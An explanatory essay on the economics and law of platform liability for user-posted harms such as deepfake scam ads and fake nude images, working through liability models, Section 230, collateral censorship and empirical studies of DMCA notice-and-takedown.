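Suppose a social network sells advertising, and a share λ of its advertisers use deepfakes of celebrities to sell fake investments. Each scammer causes harm *d* with probability θ and gains a benefit α from advertising. The platform charges every advertiser a price *p* and pays damages *w* whenever harm occurs. It also chooses how much effort *e* to put into checking advertisers, measured as the probability that it blocks a given scammer. This effort costs *c*(*e*), and each further improvement costs more than the last. Assume for now that scammers have no money, that honest advertisers do no harm,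 and that the platform never blocks an honest advertiser by mistake.

The platform's profit per advertiser is then

Π(*e*) = (1 − *e*)λ(*p* − θ*w*) + (1 − λ)*p* − *c*(*e*).

The first term comes from the scammers who get through. Each pays *p* and costs the platform θ*w* in expected damages. The second term is the revenue from honest advertisers, and the third is the cost of checking. When the platform checks a little harder, it loses the price *p* from each extra scammer it blocks and saves θ*w*. It will keep going until

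marginal cost of effort = λ(θ*w* − *p*).

Society gains and loses different amounts. Blocking a scammer prevents expected harm of θ*d* and destroys his benefit α, so the best level of effort satisfies

marginal cost of effort = λ(θ*d* − α).

These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper. One advertiser in ten is a scammer (λ = 0.1), who does $100 of harm (*d* = $100) with probability 0.5 (θ = 0.5). His benefit α is $20 and the price *p* is $10. The marginal cost of effort is *e*/(1 − *e*), which rises without limit as detection approaches perfection.

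With no liability, the right-hand side of the platform's equation is 0.1 × (0 − 10) = −1. Each scammer it blocks costs it $10 and saves it nothing, so it makes no effort. With full liability (*w* = 100), the right-hand side is 0.1 × (50 − 10) = 4, which gives *e* = 0.80. For society, the figure is 0.1 × (50 − 20) = 3, so the optimal *e* is 0.75. The platform chooses that level when 0.1 × (0.5*w* − 10) = 3, so the law must set *w* at $80.

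The results for 1,000 advertisers, of whom 100 are scammers, are:

| | Damages per harm | Effort | Scammers who get through | Expected harm | Cost of checking | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | 0 | 100 | $5,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Best liability | $80 | 0.75 | 25 | $1,250 | $636 | $1,614 |
| Full liability | $100 | 0.80 | 20 | $1,000 | $809 | $1,591 |

The net gain is the harm prevented, minus the scammers' lost benefits and the cost of checking.

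Full liability is slightly too much because the platform ignores part of what a blocked scammer loses. He loses a benefit of $20, but the platform loses only his $10 fee. Blocking 80 scammers instead of 75 prevents $250 of expected harm and destroys $100 of benefits, a gain of $150, but it adds $173 to the cost of checking. The platform still blocks the extra five because it saves $250 in damages and gives up only $50 in fees, a gain of $200. Reducing damages to $80 lowers the expected payment per scammer by $10, which equals the part of his loss that the platform ignores.

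In this example, full liability achieves almost 99% of the possible gain, while no liability achieves none of it. A legislature that couldn't calculate the right discount would therefore do much better by choosing full liability than immunity, at least if the platform makes no mistakes about honest advertisers.

Counting a swindler's gain as a benefit to society is also odd, and counting the student's amusement is odder still. If the wrongdoer's gain is excluded, the optimum becomes λθ*d* = 5 and effort should rise to about 0.83, which requires damages of $120. The conclusion that liability should be less than the harm therefore depends on the moral assumption that the wrongdoer's gain counts. That assumption is reasonable for a careless seller of a useful product but hard to defend for someone who makes sexual deepfakes.

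### If wrongdoers can pay, or victims can refuse

Platform liability is unnecessary when wrongdoers pay in full for the harm they do. A scammer who expected to pay 0.5 × $100 = $50 in damages for a benefit of $20 wouldn't advertise even if the ads were free, so the platform would have no scammers to block.

In the example, the scammer would leave even if he had to pay for only part of the harm. If he had to pay $30 per harm, his expected damages would be $15, leaving him a benefit of $5, which is less than the $10 price. The platform could keep him by cutting its price to $5, but it would then earn $5 from each of its advertisers instead of $10 from each of nine-tenths of them, so it keeps the higher price and he leaves. Scammers leave without any platform liability once they have to pay about $22 per harm.

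These are expected payments, so they depend on how likely the scammer is to be caught. In the model, the economic case for making platforms pay therefore weakens as the state gets better at finding and punishing offenders.

The right level of liability also depends on the victims' own choices. Hua and Spier extend the model to marketplaces, where a buyer can refuse to deal with a seller. If buyers know that a marketplace is full of dangerous goods, they pay less, which reduces its revenue and gives it a reason to check its sellers. Liability should then be lower. With the same numbers, if buyers can see how carefully the marketplace checks and take half of the expected harm into account, the best damages fall from $80 to $60. If they take more than 80% into account, the marketplace checks too much even without liability, and the best damages are zero.

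This argument does not apply to the classmate. She did not choose to deal with the student, the app or the model provider, and nobody who used the app paid less because of the harm to her. A victim of investment fraud is in between, since he chose to invest but did so because he misjudged the risk.

### When the platform makes mistakes

In the model so far, the platform blocks only scammers. In an extension where it can also block honest advertisers by mistake, Hua and Spier find that the best level of liability stays the same or rises. This seems surprising, because mistakes are usually a reason for less liability.

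The platform loses revenue when it wrongly blocks an honest advertiser, so it is already reluctant to check aggressively. In the full model, honest advertisers also cause occasional harm, so blocking them gives users a small benefit that the platform ignores. Both effects make the platform check less, and the second makes it check too little, which more liability corrects.

The result depends heavily on how the platform sets its price. When scammers have no money, the most profitable price equals an honest advertiser's entire benefit. Mistakenly blocking him then costs the platform as much as it costs him, so the platform takes as much care to avoid it as he would want.

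### Strict liability or negligence?

The calculations above assume strict liability. Suppose instead that a court applies negligence, sets the reasonable level of effort at 0.75 and awards the full $100 per harm against any platform that falls short. The platform avoids $1,250 in expected damages for every 1,000 advertisers by meeting the standard, so it makes exactly that effort. Negligence produces the best result here without any discount on damages. But the court has to know that 0.75 is the right standard, and the people cheated by the remaining 25 scammers get nothing from the platform.

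Hua and Spier doubt that regulators could set uniform safety standards, because platforms differ so much and their technology changes so fast. Liability for harm lets a company use its own information about what works. Their objection to regulators also applies to courts that decide negligence cases, although a judge looks at one platform at a time.

Strict liability also affects how much of an activity a company undertakes. Lichtman and Posner consider it often appropriate when the aim is to make a company do less of a harmful business, while negligence fits better when the complaint is that the company failed to control someone. A nudification app has almost no lawful business worth protecting, so a rule that shrinks the business achieves its purpose. Most of what a general social network does is useful, however, and its owners could respond to strict liability by closing features that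 millions of honest people enjoy.

But strict liability can discourage a company from looking for wrongdoing. Kraakman's survey reports the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen's argument that a firm that monitors its employees prevents some misconduct, but also discovers misconduct that outsiders might never have noticed, and others can use those discoveries against it. If that added risk of liability is large enough, the firm is better off not monitoring. The same could be true of a platform that scans for deepfakes, if its scans gave plaintiffs evidence they would otherwise lack.

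The 1995 Prodigy case created an extreme form of this incentive by making an online service liable as a publisher because it screened messages. According to Zittrain, the court acknowledged that Prodigy might want to become more passive, and treated the choice as a business decision about whether customers would pay enough for screening to cover the extra insurance.

A negligence rule avoids the problem if it holds a company liable for failing to monitor. Kraakman also describes combined rules, such as strict liability with a legal privilege for a company's internal audits, or a duty to monitor with some remaining strict liability for whatever the monitoring misses. *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) describes a separate model by Hua and Spier in which the better rule for platforms may depend on how they charge.

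### The dispute over immunity

In the United States, by contrast, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability for most content that their users supply, and courts have read it broadly. This corresponds to *w* = 0 in the example.

Spier and Van Loo argue that economics does not support such broad immunity. Many of the harms fall on people who don't use the platform, many wrongdoers can't pay, platforms earn money from the attention that harmful content attracts, and automated tools have made monitoring feasible. Congress had almost no economic research to draw on when it passed the law. Spier and Van Loo compare platforms to manufacturers, who for over a century after an 1842 English stagecoach case were largely immune from claims by people their products injured. That immunity collapsed in the 1960s, after decades of academic criticism.

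The comparison is useful only up to a point, because whether a wheel is broken doesn't depend on who inspects it, while a social network often has to judge whether a post is unlawful. Automated monitoring makes it cheaper to check a billion posts, but it can't resolve questions such as whether someone consented.

Defenders of immunity worry most about innovation. *Shielding the Messengers* (2012), a paper by the digital-rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, argues that the threat of liability makes intermediaries less willing to host other people's content. This is plausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Spier and Van Loo note that researchers have paid little attention to innovation in formal models of platform liability, even though it has influenced policymakers more than any other economic consideration. They cite a study of medical devices by Alberto Galasso and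 Hong Luo, which found that high liability raised demand for new, safer technology more than it discouraged inventors. Liability for deepfakes might similarly create a market for better detection tools. However, doctors and hospitals pay for safer devices, while it is less clear who would pay for better hosting of lawful but risky speech.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar argument for AI developers. It proposes protecting them from tort suits over users' misuse of their models if they join a system of private oversight. In a weaker version, the law would presume that the developer was not liable, but a plaintiff could rebut the presumption. Statutory duties would remain, so a state law on image generators could still apply. The proposal makes sense if the oversight prevents about as much misuse as the lawsuits would have.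 If it prevents less, the proposal weakens developers' incentive to prevent misuse.

Gatekeeper liability can also burden small firms more than large ones. A monitoring system that costs $1 million a year comes to ten cents per user for a platform with 10 million users and $10 per user for one with 100,000. A fixed cost like this protects large companies from new competitors, which conflicts with the law's aim of preserving a competitive market. Legislators can exempt small platforms, but wrongdoers may then move to them, and Kraakman's condition that gatekeepers reliably prevent misconduct would no longer hold. Legislators can also make the duty depend on size, or pay for shared tools that small platforms can use for free. Because a small firm may be judgment-proof, the threat of large damages could deter careful founders without having much effect on reckless ones.

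The remaining defence of immunity is that platforms have enough commercial reasons to remove harmful content. In the model, however, these incentives work through users who can see the risk and leave, so they do much less for bystanders. Platforms do remove a lot of harmful content. LinkedIn, for instance, uses automatic and manual investigations to find scams. But Hua and Spier quote figures from the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, showing that consumers reported losing more than $1.2 billion in 2022 to fraud that started on social media. This doesn't prove that platforms do too little, since even the best level of effort in the example lets a quarter of the scammers through.

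Congress also hoped that immunity would encourage users to protect themselves with filters and similar tools. Lichtman and Posner answer that pedestrians can protect themselves by staying at home, yet nobody thinks this should make drivers immune from liability. The law can instead leave each precaution to whoever can take it most easily. The classmate's only real precaution would have been to keep every photograph of herself off the internet. That would be a heavy burden for a 19-year-old, and it would not have stopped the student from taking a photograph himself.

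Some critics of Section 230 favor a compromise. In a white paper, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) recommends a duty of care and procedural reforms to make platforms police unlawful content better while preserving most of the value society gets from user posts.

### What changes when the content is speech

Several assumptions behind the case for liability fail when the content is an ordinary post. Most obviously, the student pays the social network nothing to post, so it can't deter people like him by charging more. It does earn some advertising revenue from the attention his picture attracts, and the equation for its effort still holds if that revenue replaces *p*. But the revenue from one post is usually tiny, so even modest liability may outweigh it.

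This reverses the lesson about mistakes. In the advertising model, a platform that wrongly blocks an advertiser loses a fee equal to the advertiser's whole benefit, but a network that wrongly removes a joke, news clip or breast-cancer photograph loses perhaps a fraction of a cent, while the person who posted it loses much more. Assaf Hamdani argued that a gatekeeper that captures little of the value of what it polices will exclude too much. More liability would then lead to more wrongful removals, and the best level of liability could be well below the best level in the advertising model.

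Readers also benefit from lawful speech, whereas in the model all the benefit of an advertisement goes to the advertiser and the platform. Thousands of people may gain something from a video that exposes a corrupt official, though none of them posted it and few would pay to see it. If the official complains that the video is a deepfake, the network's revenue gives it little reason to spend money checking whether that is true.

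Finding out whether content is harmful is expensive, and the advertising model leaves out part of this difficulty. The Laboratorium (2023) outlines a model by James Grimmelmann and Pengfei Zhang in which a platform knows only the probability that a post is harmful. It can remove the post, leave it up, or pay to learn the truth. Liability makes leaving the post up more expensive, but the platform may respond by removing it rather than investigating. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) raises the same concern about strict liability and notes that the US Supreme Court rejected it for booksellers because excessive caution by intermediaries restricts what the public can read.

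Lichtman and Posner answer the general worry by pointing out that many businesses create benefits they can't charge for. A restaurant draws crowds that then visit the neighbouring shops, but cities still enforce the health code against it. They would keep the liability and use a tax break or other subsidy to stop customers from leaving as prices rise. That could work for internet access, where the danger is that a marginal subscriber loses the whole service. It is much less convincing for a social network, which can keep the subscriber and delete her riskiest post. A subsidy would have to reward the network for leaving lawful posts up, and someone would first have to decide which posts were lawful.

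A model provider is closer to the seller of advertisements, because it often charges for its service. If the student's app pays for every image it requests, the provider can include the expected harm in its price, demand a deposit from suspicious developers or refuse to serve them. A flat monthly subscription works less well, since someone who makes holiday cards pays the same as someone who makes fake nudes of his classmates. Paying customers also request satire, art and journalism, and the provider doesn't collect the value that these images have for other people.

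## Why would a liable gatekeeper remove lawful content?

A social network that removes a lawful post loses much less than the people who wrote it or would have seen it. Hamdani (2002) called this gap incentive divergence in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?* and used numbers to show how it affects a gatekeeper that must pay in full for its users' wrongs.

His main example is a website of photographs, one in ten of which infringes copyright. Each photograph is worth 200 to the site's owner, and each infringing one causes harm of 1,000, which is also the penalty. The owner can choose between two filters, each costing 20 per photograph. Filter A catches half of the infringing photographs and removes no lawful ones. Filter B catches 60% of the infringing photographs but also removes a tenth of the lawful ones.

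| Per photograph | Net value to an owner who runs her own site and pays the penalties | Cost to a hosting company that pays the penalties |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 100 |
| Filter A | 120 | 70 |
| Filter B | 110 | 60 |

Out of every 100 photographs, filter B catches one more infringing photograph than filter A and removes nine lawful ones. An owner who runs her own site chooses filter A. Suppose instead that she has no money for penalties and rents space from a hosting company, so the law makes the company pay. The company earns the same fixed fee however many photographs it removes, so it chooses filter B.

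In theory the owner could pay the company to use filter A, which is worth 20 more per photograph to her and costs the company only 10 more. Hamdani gives several reasons why they might not make this deal. She can't easily see which filter the company uses, let alone prove it in court. A company that promised to monitor lightly would also create evidence for anyone who later sued it.

### Two thresholds for removal

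The same reasoning gives a simple rule for individual posts. Suppose a social network thinks there is a probability *q* that a post is unlawful. It earns a margin *m* from displaying the post and pays *L* if the post is unlawful. Leaving the post up earns the network *m* − *qL* on average, so it removes the post when

*q* > *m* / *L*.

For society, the post is worth *V* if it is lawful and does harm *H* if it is not. Leaving it up is worth (1 − *q*)*V* − *qH* on average, so removal is better when

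*q* > *V* / (*V* + *H*).

Suppose the network earns five cents from the post, a lawful post is worth $50 to everyone who benefits from it, and an unlawful one does $1,000 of harm, which the network must pay for in full. The network gains by removing the post if the chance that it is unlawful exceeds 0.05 / 1,000, or 1 in 20,000. Society gains only if that chance exceeds 50 / 1,050, or 1 in 21. The network therefore removes every post that falls between these two thresholds, although society would be better off if those posts stayed up. It is willing to remove almost 20,000 lawful posts to get rid of one unlawful one, when society should be willing to lose at most 20.

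If 10,000 posts each have a 1% chance of being unlawful, the network expects to pay $10 in damages on each for five cents of revenue, so it removes them all. On average, this prevents $100,000 of harm and destroys $495,000 of value. The figures are invented, but even if the network earned a hundred times as much from each post, it would still remove posts at a much lower probability of unlawfulness than would be best for society.

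### Checks, deadlines and filters

The network could avoid these losses by checking which posts are unlawful. But if it would otherwise remove a post, the most it can gain from a check is the five cents it will earn if the post is lawful. Suppose a check costs $2. For a post with a 1% chance of being unlawful, society would gain from the check, because it would prevent $10 of harm on average without removing anything lawful. But the network would rather remove the post unchecked. Higher damages wouldn't change this, since a lawful post would still be worth only five cents to the network.

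Short deadlines make this worse. If a politician complains that a video of him is fake, the person who posted it may need several days to find the original recording. A network with a 48-hour limit has to decide while still unsure, and with a threshold of 1 in 20,000, even slight doubt will lead it to remove the video.

Large platforms also rely on automated classifiers, which make many mistakes when unlawful content is rare. Suppose users upload a million posts, of which 1 in 10,000 is unlawful, and a classifier catches 95% of the unlawful posts but wrongly flags 1% of the lawful ones.

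| | Unlawful | Lawful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier correctly clears 99% of the lawful posts, yet fewer than 1% of the posts it flags are unlawful. Removing every flagged post prevents $95,000 of harm but destroys about $500,000 of value. The network still comes out ahead, because it avoids $95,000 in damages and loses only about $505 in revenue. Having people check the flagged posts at $2 each would cost the network about $20,000 and save nearly all of the $500,000, but the network would recover only about $500 in revenue.

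If 1 in 1,000 uploads were unlawful, 8.7% of flagged posts would be unlawful, and removing every flagged post would be worthwhile. Even at 1 in 10,000, using the classifier may be better than having no filter. At that rate, the average upload would cost the network ten cents in damages and earn it five, so a fully liable network with no filter would do better to close.

### Collateral censorship

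The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Smith v. California* (1959). It overturned a bookseller's conviction under a Los Angeles ordinance that made it a crime to have an obscene book in his shop, even if he didn't know what was in it. The Court accepted that the Constitution does not protect obscene books, but it reasoned that a bookseller facing strict criminal liability would tend to sell only the books he had inspected, and he could not inspect very many. His customers would lose access to books the state had no power to ban, through a censorship "hardly less virulent for being privately administered". The Court contrasted this with food, where a state may hold sellers strictly liable for impure goods.

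The Court did not decide what a bookseller must know before a state can punish him, or whether a state could sometimes require him to investigate. *Smith* is therefore a strong precedent against strict criminal liability for distributing speech, but a weaker one against liability for negligence or for ignoring a complaint. In a paper for the Hoover Institution, Keller notes that American courts have spent little time on how these principles apply to online platforms, because statutes protect them. Tushnet (2008) argues that the First Amendment leaves Congress fairly free to choose a liability rule.

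Legal scholars use the term collateral censorship for a private intermediary's suppression of other people's speech to avoid liability for it. *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity* (Wu, 2011) traces the term partly to a 1999 article by Jack Balkin. Wu points out that any liability for speech makes some speakers hold back, but intermediaries hold back more than the speaker would. A blogger who accuses a company of fraud may want to warn others, build a reputation or get revenge, and she may have seen the evidence herself. The firm that hosts her blog has none of these motives and hasn't seen the evidence. Removing her post would hardly affect its advertising revenue, which depends on having plenty of posts.

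Wu thinks this argument for immunity fails when the company is the speaker. If a chatbot invents a criminal conviction, its provider isn't deciding whether to carry someone else's accusation, so collateral censorship is a poor reason to protect it. Incentive divergence can still affect what a model provider refuses to make, since the provider loses much less by turning away a satirist than the satirist does. Wu also sees no collateral censorship problem with duties that only an intermediary could owe, such as a promise to scan a customer's email for viruses. That seems too generous, because a company with such a duty can still be liable for what it lets through but never for what it blocks.

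Officials and private parties can take advantage of this caution, which Kreimer (2006) calls censorship by proxy. Pennsylvania asked internet providers to block about 400 web addresses that allegedly contained child sexual abuse material. In all but one case the providers complied without waiting for a court, and their crude methods also blocked about 1.2 million innocent websites. When one provider insisted on a court order, the state's attorney general issued a press release that effectively accused it of abetting paedophilia. (Kreimer was one of the lawyers who challenged the law, and a federal court stopped its enforcement.)

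The company Diebold sent copyright complaints about leaked documents that revealed flaws in its voting machines. Most internet providers complied, although the complaints were plainly improper. A rule that makes a host liable only after a complaint doesn't prevent such removals, because almost any complaint will raise the probability that the content is illegal above 1 in 20,000.

A social network can delete a single picture, so it has less reason to block lawful content on the scale seen in Pennsylvania. A model provider might come closer to that scale if it refused every request to depict a real person.

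### Competition, bad publicity and profitable harm

Users can leave a network they find too strict, but this market pressure may discourage fewer needless removals than Lichtman and Posner expected. Users often don't know that a service has removed or blocked something. Hamdani reports that Microsoft's Hotmail blocked some outgoing messages for several months before its users learned that the blocking was deliberate. People also choose a service mainly for its price, its quality and who else uses it. A network known for leniency would attract the riskiest users, which would increase its expected damages.

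Lichtman and Posner also suggested that a provider could charge risky users more instead of dropping them. Kreimer replies that many services have nobody to charge. Google, for example, doesn't charge searchers or the websites in its results. A service that does charge its users would have to base the price on a group's average risk, so careful satirists would pay more because of careless ones.

Bad publicity works better against bans that people notice. In a survey of fifty American universities in 2000, 34% had blocked the music-sharing service Napster. Once the press took an interest, Hamdani says, universities began to refuse the music industry's requests to block it, citing academic freedom. But one missing post is much harder to notice than a missing website. In the example, bad publicity would have to cost the network about $50 per lawful post removed for its threshold to match society's.

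Other critics worry that platforms remove too little. Hamdani's argument is compatible with this worry because it is about gatekeepers that face full liability. If *L* is zero, as it mostly is for American platforms under Section 230, the network has no legal reason to remove anything. Even with full liability, the network would leave too much up if it earned more than about $48 from each post, which is possible for a scam advertisement but not for the student's picture.

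The International Center for Law & Economics' *Who Moderates the Moderators?* argues that anonymity and weak social norms make people more willing to break the law online, so platforms may enable harm that would not otherwise happen. It considers some loss of lawful speech acceptable to prevent that harm. The threshold formula partly supports this view, since society should accept some wrongful removals whenever *V* is finite.

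How many wrongful removals are acceptable depends on what the lawful posts are worth. If a third party posts a nude picture of someone and a network wrongly removes it, few people lose much, although an adult performer who sells pictures of herself could lose her income. A genuine video of a politician taking a bribe may be worth far more than $50, so wrongly removing it would be a much more serious mistake.

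### Lower penalties

The most obvious remedy is to reduce the damages. In the example, damages of $1.05 would raise the network's threshold to society's, but the network would then spend almost nothing looking for posts that do $1,000 of harm. Hamdani points out that if a host loses nothing when it removes a post, no penalty is low enough to stop it from removing too much. Lower penalties can work only if the company shares in the value of what it removes, as an auction site does by taking a percentage of each sale.

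Even then, the right penalty may not exist. Hamdani calculates that if the hosting company gets 10% of the photographs' value, it would prefer filter A to filter B at any penalty up to 200, but he leaves out the option of using no filter. At a penalty of 200, the company breaks even with no filter and loses 11 per photograph with filter A, because it pays the filter's whole cost and gets only a tenth of the photographs' value. Filter A is better for the company than no filter only when the penalty exceeds 420, and by then the company prefers filter B. This problem is solved if the site's owner also pays 90% of the filter's cost.

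This remedy suits fraudulent advertisements best because, as in Hua and Spier's model, a platform loses a fee whenever it rejects an honest advertiser. It is poorly suited to fake nude pictures and political videos that users post for free.

### Rules about users, monitoring and knowledge

Hamdani next suggests regulating the contract between a host and its users. The law could require the host to tell users immediately when it removes their material, so that they can send evidence that it was lawful. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 American law on online copyright complaints, partly does this. It protects a host from lawsuits over removals if the host notifies the user and lets them object. Hamdani criticises this protection because it gives hosts another reason to ignore the harm of removing lawful material.

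Evidence from users helps when they have good documents. A photographer may have a model's signed consent, and a journalist may have the original recording of a speech. But the student could claim without proof that his classmate had agreed, so his word alone should not be enough to restore the picture.

The state could instead set how carefully a host must look for unlawful posts, either through regulations or by having courts judge negligence afterwards. A host that met the standard would owe nothing for the posts it missed, so it would have no reason to remove more. Hamdani thinks that regulations provide more certainty while technology is new, whereas courts can adapt more easily as it changes. If hosts have to guess what a court will consider reasonable, they will tend to be too cautious. The International Center for Law & Economics proposes certified moderation standards to reduce this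 uncertainty. Courts would dismiss most suits early against platforms that followed those standards.

Any such standard has to count the lawful posts a method removes. A regulator that looked only at the share of unlawful posts caught would approve the classifier in the example. The standard should also rely on facts that a platform can observe. Hamdani notes that a simple text search can find most hateful messages in a chat room, but that reading a message can't show whether it is false. Similarly, a nude picture can't show whether the woman in it consented. Software that detects AI-generated images doesn't solve this, since a lawful parody may be AI-generated and an unlawful intimate picture may be a real photograph. A regulator could more usefully require a platform to block copies of a picture that it has already judged unlawful, or to confirm a celebrity's endorsement before running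 an advertisement.

Making hosts liable only for posts they know to be unlawful would reduce overremoval, but it would also discourage them from looking for such posts. eBay reportedly avoided screening auctions in 1999 for this reason. Hamdani would therefore combine a knowledge rule with a duty to monitor.

A knowledge rule also depends on what counts as knowledge. If a complaint is enough, a politician can get a genuine video removed by calling it a deepfake. Some scholars would make a host liable only for speech that a court has already found unlawful. That rule is reasonable for defamation, where the truth is often hard to establish, but it would be far too slow in the classmate's case.

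### Penalties for false complaints and wrongful removals

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act also makes people liable for knowingly false complaints. This rule suits AI-generated content rather well. The classmate knows whether she agreed to the picture, and a politician usually knows whether he said what a video shows him saying. People who complain about their own image are therefore less likely to be honestly mistaken than people who complain about copyright, and a penalty gives them a reason to tell the truth. The penalty should apply only to deliberate lies, or victims may be afraid to complain. It will do little to deter complainants who are anonymous, abroad or judgment-proof.

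Tushnet suggests considering ways to deter intermediaries from interfering with lawful speech. If the network in the example had to pay the user about $50 for each lawful post it removed, its threshold would be close to society's, and a $2 check would also become worthwhile. But few people would sue for $50, and those who did would have to prove their post was lawful. In the United States, such a rule could also face a constitutional challenge. The International Center for Law & Economics believes the First Amendment rules out laws that force platforms to host politically favoured content, and platforms would probably argue that a charge for removing posts has much the same effect.

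## What does the record of notice-and-takedown show?

In theory, hosts will remove lawful posts when a complaint exposes them to liability, and most of the evidence on whether they do comes from copyright. American law has given hosts a reason to act on copyright complaints since 1998, and Lumen, a public archive, holds millions of these complaints. Copyright is only a partial guide to deepfakes, because entertainment companies and their agents use software to send most copyright complaints, whereas the classmate would write one complaint about one picture. But in both cases, a company that didn't create the content has to decide whether to leave it up.

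### The copyright procedure

Under section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a host platform has a safe harbour from damages for its users' infringement if it follows a set procedure. The procedure applies, for example, when a broadcaster complains that a blogger's video copies its news footage.

1. The broadcaster sends the host a notice that identifies its footage and says where the blogger's video is. It states that it believes in good faith that she had no right to use the footage, and declares under penalty of perjury that it has authority to act for the copyright owner.
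2. The host promptly removes the video and tells the blogger. If it leaves the video up, it loses its safe harbour and the broadcaster can sue it.
3. The blogger can send a counter-notice, declaring under penalty of perjury that she believes the removal was a mistake. According to the US Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, she must also give her name, address and telephone number and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court.
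4. The host forwards the counter-notice to the broadcaster. It restores the video after 10 to 14 business days, unless the broadcaster sues the blogger first.

Section 512(f) of the US Code's *Limitations on liability relating to material online* makes anyone who files a complaint or counter-notice they know is false liable, including for legal fees.

The procedure favours the broadcaster. The video comes down before the blogger can answer, and it stays down for at least ten business days even if the complaint was nonsense. The blogger risks perjury if she lies about whether the removal was a mistake, but the broadcaster risks it only if it lies about its authority. Section 512(f) rarely helps her, because courts have not held senders liable for claims that they honestly believed. Diebold did lose a case in 2004 over its complaints about the leaked voting-machine documents. A federal appeals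 court later required copyright owners to consider fair use before they complain. (Fair use is the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission, for purposes such as criticism and teaching.)

### Three studies of the American system

*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) is the most thorough study of this procedure. The first of its three parts draws on surveys and interviews with 29 online services and six senders of notices. Most of the services received fairly few notices, and their staff read them. A few large services received so many automated notices that they relied mainly on software to process them. Some went further than the law required, for example by filtering uploads or letting trusted companies delete material directly.

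Many of the services said they removed material when they were unsure whether a complaint was valid. One described leaving material up after a false notice as "betting the company", because American copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work. Hamdani predicted this behaviour, although companies have an interest in telling researchers that the law puts them under pressure. WILMap's *DMCA Classic, DMCA Turbo* (2016), former Google lawyer Daphne Keller's summary of the study, adds that small hosts handle defamation and hate speech complaints in much the same way in countries where the law requires them to remove such content.

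For the second part, the researchers took six months of complaints from Lumen, from May to October 2013. These contained more than 108 million requests, each to remove one item. The researchers and a team of law students read a random sample of 1,826 requests.

| Problem | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| The material was plainly not the work named in the request | 4.2% |
| The request made the material hard to locate | 10.6% |
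| The request identified no specific work | 4.6% |
| The material might be fair use | 7.3% |
| The complaint was about something other than copyright | 2.3% |
| The request raised questions about its validity | 28.4% |

Some requests had more than one problem. The report is unclear on whether the 28.4% includes the 4.2%, though its headline figure of "nearly 30%" suggests it does.

The mismatches often came from crude keyword searches. A British music trade body trying to protect works by the singer Usher targeted a film called *The House of Usher*. An agent for HBO trying to protect the series *Girls* targeted an episode of *New Girl*. Another agent, MarkMonitor, sent more than 57,000 requests about file-sharing sites that had closed months earlier.

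In the full collection, 4.2% is about 4.5 million requests. Urban and colleagues give a range of 2 to 7 million, but they use the same margin of error for every figure, and that margin suits a share near 50%. The usual formula, applied to a share of 4.2%, gives roughly 3.6 to 5.5 million.

The 28.4% of requests labeled "questionable" are those that needed a closer look, and the share that targeted lawful material could be a good deal lower. A request that links to a page of search results instead of a single file is defective, but every file on the page may be pirated. A request that raises a fair use question may turn out to be valid when a lawyer examines it. A notice with no visible defects can also be wrong, for example if it targets a video that its creator had permission to make.

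The third part examined requests about Google Image Search, which resemble complaints about deepfakes more closely. Individuals and small businesses sent most of them, usually about material on social media, blogs and personal websites. Of 1,732 sampled requests, 70.2% were questionable. One woman in Sweden, whom the researchers call Ella Miller, sent 52.9% of the sample. She used copyright forms to complain about posts she considered defamatory or threatening. Without her requests, the questionable share was 36.8%.

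Like Miller, other people used copyright law for another purpose. About 6% of the remaining requests raised privacy concerns, typically because the sender appeared in a photograph. These requests were invalid as copyright complaints, since the photographer usually owns the copyright, but some of the senders may have had a legitimate grievance. An error rate for copyright notices includes these requests as misuse. A removal procedure for intimate images would give some of these senders a proper way to complain.

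### Objections to the study

The most common objection is that the data come almost entirely from Google. IPWatchdog (2016) points out that 99.8% of the requests in the second study went to Google's web search. Urban and colleagues concede that they can't extend their findings to all notices. More than 95% of the requests came through a Google programme for trusted bulk senders, and over two-thirds targeted file-sharing or file-search sites. Complaints to a small blog host could easily be better or worse. The consequences of removal also differ, because a page stays online when a search engine removes a link to it, but a host that removes a video may destroy the only copy.

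Google also helped pay for the research, through a gift to The American Assembly at Columbia University. The researchers disclosed this and say that neither Google nor their other funder, the Sloan Foundation, directed the work or saw the results before publication. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* accepts this but argues that the researchers sympathised with Google. The researchers' recommendations mostly add burdens for people who send notices, but their counting rules favoured the senders. In the 26% of cases where reviewers could no longer see the targeted material, they assumed that the request was valid unless something else suggested otherwise.

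The Nova essay's stronger objection is that the study lumps clerical mistakes together with abuse and flags remixes and cover versions as possible fair use, although a cover version normally needs a licence. Urban and colleagues acknowledge that they did not do a full fair use analysis. They also interviewed nobody whose material a service had removed, so their account of how such people behave is second-hand.

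The essay's complaint about Miller is weaker. Her large share of the image requests reflects how prolific she was, since she sent nearly a million requests to Google's services during the six months, most of them about web search. The essay treats that share as a sampling accident that the researchers should have corrected by drawing again. A few people or companies can dominate other collections too. In Sharon Bar-Ziv and Niva Elkin-Koren's study of notices about Israeli websites, a single sender was responsible for 65% of the sample, according to a 2021 review of takedown research by Erickson and Kretschmer. An average error rate may therefore depend heavily on the habits of one sender.

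The essay also addresses how nearly 30% of requests could be questionable when Google reported acting on about 97% of them. Google's figure measures how often it complied, not how often it should have. Google reported rejecting only 2.5% of requests in 2011 and 2012. If it rejected a similar share in 2013, it rejected too few to catch every mismatch. It probably removed some links that had nothing to do with the complaint.

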